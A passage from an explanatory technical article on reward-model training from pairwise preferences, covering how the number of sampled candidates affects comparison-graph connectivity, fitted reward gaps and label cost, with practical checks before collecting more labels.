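|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2,450 |
| 4 | 4% | 580 |
| 8 | 8% | 29 |
| 16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

At $N=100$, the graph is a star around the best response and gives no information about the order of the other 99. If the rejected response is always the worst, the graph has only one edge.

Pukdee and colleagues prove bounds on the connectivity degree for a simplified version, in which the rejected response is an independent random draw. For a flexible class of rewards, the upper bound has the form

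$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}\le D\,\mathbb E\big[P(A)^N+P(A)\big],$$

where $A$ contains the responses below some reward cutoff, $P(A)$ is the probability of sampling one of them and $D$ is a constant. The term $P(A)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ candidates, and therefore the chosen response, fall below the cutoff. It shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The other term doesn't shrink, because poor responses still appear as rejected ones.

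A larger $N$ also has an advantage, because it increases the reward differences to be learned. In the simplified version, the fitted reward with unlimited data is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response is chosen and how often it is sampled. The difference in reward between two responses grows in proportion to $N$, so an error of a given size is less likely to reverse their order.

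These differences keep the order of the true rewards, but their size depends on the collection method. In the 100-response case, with the same responses and judge, the fitted gap between the best response and the one ranked 50th from the bottom is 2.1 with $N=4$ and 10.5 with $N=16$. With the same KL penalty, a policy trained on the $N=16$ rewards would concentrate far more strongly on the best response. With the usual rejected responses, an unerring judge never prefers the worse response, so the fitted gaps grow without limit unless a bound or a penalty stops them.

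The best $N$ therefore depends on how many pairs the developer can collect. On synthetic data, larger values gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but $N=2$ matched or beat them from 8,192 pairs upwards. At 131,072 pairs, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher with $N=2$ than with $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama 3.1 8B, larger values again helped when there were few pairs. For example, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. With more pairs, $N=2$ matched the larger values but did not beat them.

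Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce, but this depends on what counts as a label. They say that finding the best of $N$ responses takes at most about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament needs $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for 16 responses. If developers pay for each comparison, the 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ require 30,720 votes, almost four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The recommendation makes more sense when a judge can pick the best response at a glance, as with images. A developer who runs a tournament should keep all 15 results, because together they connect all 16 responses, while the final pair connects only two.

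The choice of responses to sample also matters, because the fitted gap between two responses grows with the share of samples whose quality lies between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with $N=4$ by changing how often they sampled responses of different quality. On safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This fits their prediction, because mediocre answers lie between the harmful and acceptable ones that a safety test compares.

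### What to check before buying more labels

The first step is to count the components for each prompt. If there are several, it is safer to join them with more than one comparison, using different responses each time, because a single comparison would be a bridge, the only link between two groups of responses.

Once the graph is connected, a pair whose effective resistance is far above the average of $99/M$ indicates a bottleneck. In the earlier example with 50 old and 50 new answers, the standard error between the groups was 0.46 with a single bridge. Adding 180 votes, 20 on each of nine new cross-group pairs with different responses, would reduce it to 0.17. Spreading those votes within the groups would have almost no effect on it.

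The same nine pairs create nine independent loops between the groups, which had none before. The next check is to look for such loops. Some pairs also need repeated votes, preferably from different judges, to distinguish lasting deviations from chance.

Finally, a developer should check whether the compared pairs resemble those that the policy will choose between. They can sample pairs from a partly trained policy and calculate their effective resistance, or use the connectivity degree if the reward depends on features. Votes on about 400 of these pairs would measure the reward model's accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If accuracy is clearly lower than on ordinary held-out votes, the next labels should go to similar pairs. The developer needs to repeat this check after each round because the policy changes as it trains.
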